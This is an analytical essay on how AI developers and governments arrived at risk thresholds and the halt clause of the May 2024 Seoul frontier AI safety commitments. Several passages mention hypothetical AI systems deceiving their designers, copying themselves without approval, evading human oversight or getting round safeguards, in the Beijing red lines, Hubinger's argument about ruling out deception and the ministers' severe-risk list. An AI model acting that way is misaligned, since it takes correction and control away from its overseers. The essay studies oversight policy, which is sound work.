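A company would then set its thresholds in advance. The government wanted these to include observations specific and testable enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. "Dangerous help with biology" would be too vague, but a company could use "at least three of ten biology graduates complete this protocol with the model's help, and none without it", although someone would still have to justify choosing three as the cutoff. The government also suggested lower buffer thresholds, so that a company would have to act before a model reached the most worrying level.

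For each threshold, the company would commit to particular mitigations, put them in place, and then assess the residual risk. In the example, the tester still gets through after the company has added the filters it promised, so the assessment would show that the agreed mitigation was not enough. The government suggested "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard from British safety law, as one possible criterion for accepting the remaining risk.

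The company would also prepare to pause development or deployment in case a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were ready. It might warn customers that they could lose access and plan how to limit the disruption, because pausing is much harder for a company that has sold its service on the assumption that it will never be interrupted.

The company would consult governments and other outsiders when it set its thresholds. It would tell the authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before deployment, after it had assessed the residual risk. The board might approve the policy, named individuals might be accountable for the main decisions, and outsiders might verify that the company was following the policy.

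The government called these lines "risk thresholds" but tied them to dangerous capabilities, so they combine the risk and capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues later separated. It also conceded that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and let companies rely on other evidence, such as expert forecasts. This was sensible, but it undercuts the requirement that observers agree, because informed people's forecasts tend to differ.

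The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, not policy that anyone had to enact. It thought companies themselves were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, so a company could adopt the risk assessment without committing to pause. The UK Government's press summary, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, was firmer. It said that under responsible capability scaling, firms would set out ahead of time the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow or pause their work.

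### What the companies answered

The UK Government announced replies from six companies on the same day. It also lists a policy from Inflection, which answered late. The scores in the table cover all nine areas and come from *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

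| Company | Position on thresholds, October 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would pause scaling or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a model's level. | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | It was exploring categories of risk, with recommended mitigations for each. | 75% |
| Microsoft | It and OpenAI had agreed capability thresholds that triggered a review before release. | 75% |
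| OpenAI | It was still writing its framework. | 74% |
| Amazon | It gave no threshold. | 58% |
| Meta | It had not published a policy on capability scaling. | 48% |

Only Anthropic directly answered the question about stopping. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company restated its commitment to pause and said it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, so that competition would push them to solve safety problems.

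Microsoft had capability thresholds, but crossing one triggered only a review by the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI. The board, which had already reviewed GPT-4, made decisions only about deployment, not about whether to train a model, OpenAI (2023) explained. OpenAI expected its own forthcoming framework to go further and provide for "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes. Microsoft also repeated its support for licensing, which would have taken some of these decisions away from companies.

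Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a scheme the company was considering. Before training, it would assign each model to a risk category by comparing the model's expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, it would watch for results well above the forecast. Afterwards, the burden of proof would sensibly fall on any team that wanted to relax the mitigations, which would have to persuade an expert committee. However, the company proposed this as a way to decide how much protection a model needs, not as a promise to stop.

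Amazon replied that measuring capabilities objectively was "an evolving science" and that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond what a malicious person could do with the internet alone. It also argued that capability does not necessarily correlate with risk. This is a fair objection to capability thresholds, since the same ability is much more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only ten vetted researchers use. But Amazon did not propose a risk threshold instead.

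Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues graded the replies against the 42 practices they found in the government's paper. They gave two points if a company met a practice, one if it possibly did and none if it did not, and at least two people checked each score. They found that only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling, and they called this gap a particular priority. The overall percentages do not show the gap because all 42 practices count equally. Microsoft scored 75%, largely because of areas such as security, although it referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished document on scaling. The team described its work as a rapid review and invited criticism of its method.

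Anthropic's policy also had gaps when compared with the government's paper. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their top recommendation was that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds for their safety levels. Two honest observers could disagree about whether a model meets a standard like "substantially increase the risk".

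### A conditional pause or permission to continue?

AI safety researchers were already arguing about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) before the Bletchley summit. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An RSP also calls for a pause, but only if a test finds a dangerous capability.

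Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft its policy, thought this was an improvement. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He had sympathy for those who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic, because companies and governments would have to give up too much straight away. Under a conditional pause, he argued, companies would give up only possible future profits, which people find easier to promise. Once most leading companies had signed up, governments could make the same commitments mandatory for the rest.

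Hubinger's plan relies on distinguishing capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought that careful engineers could already do the first reliably, but nobody knew how to do the second. Early on, companies could use capability evaluations to show that their models were too weak to take over. Later, they would be stuck until they understood their models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and he wanted the policies to make that gap explicit.

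Christiano made a more modest case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He believed that even preliminary policies, such as Anthropic's, reduced risk because they made certain protections urgent and raised the chance of a pause if those protections came too slowly. But he did not think they could replace regulation.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI, writing as simeon_c (2023), objected that these policies left out core parts of ordinary risk management and made it easy to promise a lot and deliver little. An engineer in an established industry would start by asking how likely the harm is and how much of it people will accept. Anthropic started with its models' abilities and never put a number on acceptable harm. Campos argued that if a company cannot rule out a 1% risk of human extinction,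 which he believed was the case at ASL-3, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling". He proposed calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

The name also annoyed a commenter on Hubinger's post, who pointed out that a "responsible fishing policy" implies that the fishing will go on. Another complained that the actual policies were far vaguer than the ideal their defenders described. This commenter thought that at ASL-4, where the danger of losing control of a model becomes serious, Anthropic was in effect asking the public to let it keep scaling and trust it to work something out.

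Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that no responsible scaling was then possible and that the world should aim for an indefinite pause. He ranked Anthropic's policy best and OpenAI's close behind, but gave every company an F. He wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company posed, so that the public would not have to rely on the company's own assessment. He also asked what would happen if the leading companies hit their limits and stopped while small groups were not far behind, a problem that a threshold in one company's policy does not address.

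In the original version of its page, reposted as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, ARC Evals called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major AI catastrophe. After readers complained, ARC Evals revised the page on 26 October to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

Hubinger and Soares both thought that advanced AI could kill everyone, and much of their dispute was about what companies and governments could be persuaded to do. Campos had a good point that the policies didn't quantify risk, though in 2023 nobody could have given a defensible probability for any of these harms. Anthropic could still have stated how much risk it would accept, even without being able to measure it precisely, which would at least have given outsiders a stated limit to challenge.

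### Stopping rules from OpenAI, Beijing and Google DeepMind

In December 2023, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which called for rating each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. After mitigation, a model had to score medium or below in every area for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

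OpenAI had therefore set two limits, far apart. A model that could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, for example, would score high. If the safeguards didn't lower that score, OpenAI could not release the model but could keep making it more capable. Whether this was cautious depended on where OpenAI set the levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first welcomed the document. An update a day later said that the structure seemed good but that the high and critical levels seemed far too high. It warned that a system might well be able to kill everyone without reaching critical in any area.

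Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. For autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, the framework defined "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company planned to test models often enough to get a warning before they reached these levels. If a warning came before the mitigations were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other measures, such as designing more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a critical level unprotected. The option to take other measures gave it more freedom than Anthropic had allowed itself. Google DeepMind did not expect to have the whole framework working until early 2025.

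Between these two documents, in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a much more absolute rule. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Their statement set out red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The statement also said that no system should seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it might cross any of these lines.

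The scientists put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines. Under the Beijing rule, a developer with no convincing evidence either way would have to stop, whereas Anthropic's policy lets training continue until a test triggers a pause. But the scientists could not bind any company, and they left open some of the same questions as the G7, including how much help with a weapon counts as "substantial".

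### Why the wording changed by Seoul

No drafts or minutes of the Seoul negotiations are public, so the origin of the wording has to be inferred from what companies and governments published before and after the summit.

Companies adopted thresholds before governments did. By the time the summit opened on 21 May, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published rules for when to stop, and those rules shared a common source. Google DeepMind (2024) described its framework as broadly following responsible capability scaling, like the other two companies' policies, and OpenAI credits the METR proposal in its more recent Frontier Governance Framework. British officials knew of the idea early. ARC Evals cited a speech by Donelan that discussed responsible scaling, and Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* shows that the company sent its answers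 in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the government's paper came out.

This precedent explains where the idea came from better than why sixteen companies signed up to it, because thirteen of them had no such framework. Several months after Seoul, *The current state of RSPs* (2024) still counted only the other three, among the leading developers, as having one. Google DeepMind's example is also ambiguous, since it published its framework four days before the summit began and may have done so because it already knew what it was about to sign. The day before the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) called for the summits to drive progress towards "a common, global approach to frontier AI safety".

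The case for British influence is stronger and rests mostly on vocabulary. ARC Evals wrote of "limits", and Anthropic of "capability thresholds" and "safety levels". The British government wrote of risk thresholds that a company sets in advance, with outside consultation, and of residual risk after mitigation. The Seoul commitments, which Britain wrote and announced jointly with South Korea, follow the British pattern by setting the threshold in terms of risk and applying the halt to the risk that remains after mitigation. Eight months before Seoul, Britain had also gone beyond the topics in the White House text by asking companies about stopping.

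Governments also influenced the companies. Anthropic wrote that its own policy reflected "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States, as well as the work of ARC Evals. The choice of the word "intolerable" remains unexplained. British officials wrote of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" risk in their 2023 paper. Britain's safety regulators have divided risks into tolerable and intolerable for decades, so a civil servant might easily have borrowed the term from them, but no published document shows this. It is also unclear what South Korea contributed, or what the companies asked the two governments to remove.

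Better tests are a less convincing explanation. Governments became much more interested in testing during these months. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in October 2023, and according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders at Bletchley agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing. But only two months after the White House commitments, Anthropic had promised to pause while describing its own tests for biological risks as "fundamentally difficult", and in October the British government doubted that tests could reliably detect all the risks. Just after Seoul, Koessler and colleagues still thought that nobody could rely on estimates of risk. Tests had advanced enough to make a capability threshold usable, but companies still could not use them to determine whether a risk had become intolerable.

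Pressure for a pause shaped the company policies more clearly than it shaped the governments' text. ARC Evals wanted its scheme to appeal to people who favoured a moratorium, and Hubinger presented RSPs as a better way to get what those people wanted. A link to the governments' text is only plausible, since a conditional halt would have let ministers respond to the alarm without stopping an industry they wanted to attract. No minister or official is on record as giving this reason for the Seoul wording, though the British government did warn against stifling innovation in its October 2023 paper. The Beijing scientists seem to have had even less influence, since the companies promised to set their own thresholds rather than adopt common red lines.

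Companies probably accepted the promise mainly because it required little of them. The three that already had frameworks had to do little that was new at Seoul. OpenAI's progress report nine months later, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), began its account of frontier risk with the framework the company had published in December 2023. These three companies also had a commercial reason to want rivals to make the same promise, because a pause costs a company much more if its competitors keep going.

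The pledge's immediate demand on the other thirteen was to write a document with thresholds they would choose themselves. Hubinger had predicted in 2023 that companies would readily accept restrictions that applied only to more powerful models in the future. But companies can easily sign an undemanding promise in almost any wording, so the light burden cannot explain why the governments asked for this one. Amazon and Meta, which had published no thresholds in October, have not explained what had persuaded them by May to promise some.

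## What the Seoul commitments of May 2024 required

The sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had six home governments between them. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics), and two were from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China.

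The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. In one sentence near the top of the text, the companies affirm all eight White House promises, from red-teaming to building AI for the world's greatest challenges, as "current best practices". The new material follows in eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, VI covers responsibility inside the company, and VII and VIII cover what outsiders may learn.

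The commitments apply only to frontier AI. This includes models that merely match the most advanced ones, so the scope is wider than that of the White House clause. But Koessler and colleagues noticed that an earlier British definition, otherwise identical, had referred to "today's most advanced models", and that without the word "today's" the frontier advances as models improve. The commitments may therefore not cover a company that reaches a dangerous ability well after the leaders, which is also true of the White House clause on one reading.

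### Paragraphs I to V

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle". They must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider tests by outsiders and governments, again as appropriate.

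An assessment before training can only be a forecast. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggested how outsiders could check one. A company would disclose the expected length of the training run, the computation and data it will use, and the expected capability of the model. Developers know roughly how capability grows with computation and data, so these figures should be consistent. If a company forecast a modest model from a run ten times larger than any before it, a government would have good reason to ask questions. Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies already have this information, though they may regard dates and computing budgets as trade secrets. The Seoul text doesn't specifically require any of these disclosures.

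In Paragraph II, unlike in the 2023 texts, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They also promise to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds and to monitor how close it is to breaching them.

The drafters did not specify who decides that a risk is intolerable. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), published two days later by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the text to mean that the company decides, which is the natural reading. Under the commitments, the company should get input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

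The thresholds should also align with international agreements to which the company's home government is a party. The text doesn't name any. The Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious candidate, but it bans the weapons outright, so it doesn't set an acceptable probability that a chatbot will help someone make one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea of an intolerable risk to this kind of treaty, in which governments prohibit something instead of managing it, and counts the Seoul commitments among the first such efforts in AI. But the Seoul prohibition is much more conditional. A signatory may keep a model with a dangerous ability if it judges the safeguards good enough, while a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention may not keep a stock of nerve gas, however well it is guarded.

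A closing note to the text allows companies to define thresholds using capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment context or other risk factors, in any combination, so a company could comply without stating a probability. The note adds one condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." That rules out a threshold such as "when the model becomes too dangerous", but the note doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment. The British paper of October 2023 had recommended thresholds on which several observers with the same information would agree, but a company arguably meets the Seoul condition if its own staff can assess a breach using confidential tests.

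In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. They do not have to name particular safeguards in advance. The paragraph's two examples of mitigations are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights.

The word "unreleased" allows for companies that publish their weights. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Nick Clegg of Meta supported "democratizing access", and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute said it was committed to making its language models open source. The commitments do not forbid publishing weights, but they should make it harder to justify for a dangerous model, because the company can count few safeguards once anyone can download the model and train its refusals away.

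Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and it includes the halt clause. In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in these measures, including how they define thresholds, and to monitor whether their mitigations still work. Monitoring matters because a filter that held up in testing can fail once someone publishes a way around it.

The remaining paragraphs add little outside control. Companies will publish how they implement the commitments unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share any withheld details with trusted actors such as governments. Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so. The forum post *New voluntary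 commitments AI Seoul Summit* points out that this commits companies to explain whether outsiders take part, not to involve them.

### One threshold with two jobs

In paragraph II, the threshold is the point at which a company needs safeguards, but in paragraph IV it is the level the risk must stay below once those safeguards are working.

A company that sets its threshold as a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, can compare it with the risk both before and after mitigation. A capability threshold works only before mitigation, because a model that can design a pathogen can still do so after its developer puts a filter in front of it. A company that uses capability thresholds, which the closing note allows, therefore needs a second standard to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

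Companies later wrote their policies this way. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Amazon and Meta had joined the day before the summit. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes two thresholds. The first is an "enabling" capability, and the second is a test of whether the company can safely deploy the model or train it further with its safeguards in place. The second test determines whether the company has to halt. It depends on a judgement about the model's abilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to cope, and the Forum acknowledges that risk estimates in this field are mostly qualitative.

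### The halt clause

Paragraph IV contains three commitments, each stricter than the one before. Companies will set out the processes they "intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. Under those processes, they will develop and deploy the model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They also commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds.

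"In the extreme" may describe the last step on a scale of responses, after stronger safeguards and a temporary pause have failed. Or it may add a condition, so that a company has to stop only when the situation is extreme, and not when a model is slightly over the limit. The UK government's announcement suggests the second reading, because it says "In the most extreme circumstances". The first fits the text better, because the sentence before it in the commitments already rules out further work if the residual risk would reach the threshold or go even slightly over it.

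The word "cannot" distinguishes pausing a model from abandoning it. A company that has not yet built adequate safeguards has to wait until it has, and if it cannot build them, it has to give the model up. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier, welcomed a promise to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe", which describes only a pause. The text sets no date by which a company must conclude that it has failed, so in practice an abandonment could be hard to tell from a very long pause.

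The clause makes no exception for cost or competition. A company that can apply an effective safeguard must do so, even if it would make the model too slow to sell. ARC Evals had suggested letting a company continue if its rivals were more dangerous, and Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its rules in an emergency. The Seoul text contains neither exception, so it is stricter on this point than the approach it was based on.

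The pledge is much weaker on who decides, because the words "they assess" leave the decision to the company. The company should consider outside evaluations where appropriate, but no outsider can overrule it. The words "would stay below" also call for a forecast, without stating how confident the company must be. If a company's best estimate were just under its limit, but its analysts thought the true figure could easily be ten times higher, whether it halted or proceeded would depend on how cautious it was. It could claim to have kept the promise either way.

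#### Why development matters

The halt clause covers development as well as deployment. Even if a company never releases a model, a thief could copy the weights, an employee could misuse them, or the model could cause trouble while working on the company's own systems. But keeping a model in-house is usually less risky than releasing it, so a company could conclude that it may continue training a model it may not yet deploy.

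This half of the clause depends on testing during training, which companies promised only "as appropriate". A company that tests a model only after training ends cannot stop the training in time. Belfield notes that training runs produce surprises even after careful forecasting, and wants companies to publish how they will monitor for these surprises, as long as the details don't help an attacker.

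The forum post calls it unfortunate that the commitments do not mention internal deployment, since much of the danger may come from companies using their own models to do AI research. The drafters did not define "deploy", but this gap may be smaller than it seems, because a company that uses a model internally is either deploying it or still developing it, and the clause covers both. The larger problem is that a company may use such a model without anyone outside knowing it exists.

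The clause also does not require companies to withdraw a released model or delete its weights, though they may include withdrawal in their processes. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) therefore gives the policy a misleading name. A kill switch turns off a running machine, while the halt clause is about whether to build or release a model. Crossing a threshold does not trigger a halt by itself, since the company may go ahead if its mitigations bring the risk back down.

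### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a company sets its threshold at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its new model leads to a mass-casualty event. It estimates that without safeguards the chance would be 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the threshold.

The company then adds filters, checks on users and tighter security, and estimates that together they remove 80% of the risk. That leaves a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit, so the company must halt. If it can improve the safeguards until they remove 95%, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000 and it may proceed.

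The safeguards have to remove more than 1 − T/R of the risk, where T is the threshold and R is the risk without safeguards. In this case T/R is 1/10, so they have to remove more than 90%. Removing exactly 90% is not enough, because the remaining risk would equal the threshold and the text requires it to stay below.

| Share of risk removed | Left over if the starting risk is 1 in 1,000 | Left over if the starting risk is 1 in 2,500 |
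|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 5,000: halt | 1 in 12,500: proceed |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000: halt | 1 in 25,000: proceed |
| 95% | 1 in 20,000: proceed | 1 in 50,000: proceed |

The last column has the same model and safeguards. Only the company's estimate of the starting risk is lower, which reduces the share of that risk it has to remove from 90% to 75%. The estimate depends on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how skilled they are, so two honest teams could easily differ by a factor of 2.5.

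The 90% is no easier to establish. If the company sends 1,000 dangerous requests through its filters and they block 950, it has shown that the filters block 95% of requests, not that its safeguards remove 95% of the risk, because an attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, and one success makes the attacker as dangerous as if there were no filter.

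With two attempts, an attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The residual risk is then about 1 in 10,300, which is just low enough for the company to proceed. With three attempts, the chance rises to about 14% and the residual risk to about 1 in 7,000, so the company must halt. With twenty attempts, the chance is about 64% and the residual risk is about 1 in 1,560. The company's duty to halt therefore depends on whether it bans people after their second attempt or their third, and on whether they can open a new account.

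A company under pressure to launch will be tempted to choose the assumption that lets it proceed. The Seoul commitments do not require companies to divide the estimate among separate assessors, but Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could. For instance, one assessor could judge how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack and another how much it helps them obtain the materials, so that no single assessor could easily sway the total estimate.

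Even if every company estimates its risks honestly and keeps its promise, the risks can add up to a large total across the industry. If each of the sixteen signatories released one model with a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, and the risks were additive, the total would be 16 in 20,000, or 1 in 1,250 a year. That is nearly as high as the risk from the single unprotected model.

### What the text fixes and what it leaves open

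The companies took on four things that an outsider can check:

- They would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.
- The framework would contain thresholds, defined so that somebody can assess whether a model has breached them.
- An explanation of how the company chose the thresholds should come with them, along with specific examples of intolerable situations. The drafters wrote "should" here and "will" for the thresholds themselves.
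- The framework would set out what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to and including a halt.

These points were left to each company:

- the level of risk that is intolerable
- the unit in which to express it
- the evidence that a model is above or below it
- the person or body that assesses the evidence
- the meaning of "as appropriate", which appears four times in the numbered paragraphs and qualifies testing during training, the use of outside evaluations, and the role of governments
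- when to change the approach, provided that the company gives its reasons in public

Companies could choose from a very wide range of risk levels. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities regarded a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office set that limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. An AI company could adopt either figure, or one far looser than both, and still meet the wording of paragraph II. Governments had no figure of their own, and 27 nations agreed only to begin developing shared thresholds, according to the UK government's report on the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

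The unit matters almost as much. A yearly limit suits a company's planning cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that someone may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so most of the harm would fall outside a twelve-month window. A company also has to decide whether to set a separate limit for each danger. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company that allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control accepts about 3 in 10,000 overall, which a reader who sees only one limit could easily miss.

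British officials still treated these matters as unsettled after the summit. For a conference in November 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute asked companies and researchers how to validate thresholds, whether thresholds should rest on capabilities alone, and who should set them and why. UK AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) lists all the topics. Under the commitments, the companies were already setting their own thresholds and were due to publish them three months after the conference.

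#### The freedom to change

The last open point, whether a company can change its threshold later, could undo the others. Paragraphs IV and V both refer to "pre-defined" thresholds, so a company is supposed to choose its limit before it knows the result. But the preamble allows a company's approach to all eight paragraphs to evolve, without a waiting period or anyone's consent. The company in the example, stuck at 80%, could raise its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, publish its reasons and release the model with a residual risk of 1 in 5,000.

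The wording offers some protection, because the companies justified this freedom to revise by "the evolving state of the science". A company could comfortably rely on that reason if it had learned more about how attacks happen, but would be stretching it if it were only worried about a competitor's launch. Some freedom to revise is also necessary, because a limit written in 2024 could turn out to be too lax or too strict. In the UK government's announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed.

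### A promise to stop, on the companies' own terms

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called the agreement a world first because so many leading AI companies from around the world had accepted the same commitments. Individual companies had already promised to pause, and the G7 had declared some AI systems unacceptable, but competing developers had never jointly promised to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the halt clause a "strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was excited to see so many companies agree to set red lines.

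The best argument for the commitments requires little trust in the companies. An employee who wanted to delay a dangerous model could now cite a common rule, and the company would have to publish its own version of it. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for national regulation.

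A commenter on the forum post explained how that might work by imagining dodgy water companies that sign a voluntary compact to assess the risk of sewage spills. The compact probably prevents only a few spills, but a year later the government can ask the companies to make the same assessments public and dare them to back out. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* comes close to calling the Seoul commitments the best possible short of every company adopting one specific policy.

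Computer Weekly quoted Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the AI company Luminance, who called the commitments a "promising start" but argued that companies with a stake in the result cannot be relied on to assess themselves. Sloan added that the agreement had no legal force, specified no thresholds and did not apply to developers who had not signed. If a company halted work on a capability, a rival outside the pledge could therefore still release it.

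Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulators to have the power to block a release. Drug companies have to meet standards they don't set, and a regulator decides whether their products go on sale. The institute's researchers also warned that existing tests of AI models are easy to manipulate, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. If so, companies that both set the limit and run the tests could avoid a halt by choosing a lenient limit or manipulating the tests.

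There was already some reason to doubt that the companies would follow through. Four leading developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department about this and about when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Bengio said the promise would obviously have to be accompanied by regulation.

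Freshfields defended voluntary commitments as a long-standing tool for governing new technology, and thought it particularly significant that American and Chinese companies had both signed. There was little prospect of a binding treaty covering the same companies in May 2024. That is a good answer to people who wanted a law at once, but it does not address the problem of companies choosing their own risk limits. A company that sets its limit at 1 in 100 could release the model in the example with no safeguards, since the model's risk of 1 in 1,000 is already well below that limit.

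The critics are right that most of the promise's content was still unspecified in May 2024. As its supporters say, the form was new, and a public limit gives outsiders something definite to criticize, but only if they read the documents. According to the forum post, almost nobody paid attention to what the existing policies contained, and people mainly noticed which companies had a policy. A company could therefore publish a nearly meaningless framework and get much the same credit as a company with a strict one.

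METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) reports that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the commitments by December 2025 had published a framework. Eight of those frameworks included conditions for halting development.

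## The governments' plan for shared thresholds

On 22 May 2024, the day after the sixteen companies made their promise, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to work on thresholds too. Their plan is in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Five of the companies' six home governments joined the agreement. The sixth, China, attended the ministers' meeting but did not join, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

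In paragraph 1.2, the ministers accepted a role in working with companies, civil society, academics and other countries to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They also accepted a role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 cover two dangers that could count as severe. One is a model that can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The G7's list of dangers had also included cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. A shorter list should have made agreement easier, but "meaningfully" is as open to interpretation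 as the G7's "substantial". Tendencies are also harder to test than abilities. Hubinger had argued seven months earlier that nobody knew how to test whether a model would try to do something dangerous.

In paragraph W3, the ministers planned to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. They had less than nine months, and even if they fully succeeded, they would produce only proposals. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* made the plan sound stronger than it was, because the ministers did not specify what anyone would have to do about a model that crossed their thresholds.

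### Severe for governments, intolerable for companies

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's announcement that companies would establish thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe".

Suppose the governments had agreed that a model poses a severe risk if it enables most novices to complete the main steps in making a known pathogen. A company whose model did this would know that the model needed safeguards. The company would then apply its own threshold to decide whether those safeguards were enough.

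If governments and companies had both done their part, every company would have had to start taking precautions at the same level of model ability, set by the governments. But each company would still have set its own threshold for stopping work, so it could have accepted that its model was dangerous, judged its own filters good enough and released it.

People close to the subject often missed this difference. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* described both the 27 countries and the 16 companies as having committed to setting risk thresholds. Some newspaper readers may also have thought that governments had a definite role in the companies' thresholds. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reported that companies would develop them "in concert with" their home governments and international agreements, but the companies had promised only to take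 input from governments "as appropriate".

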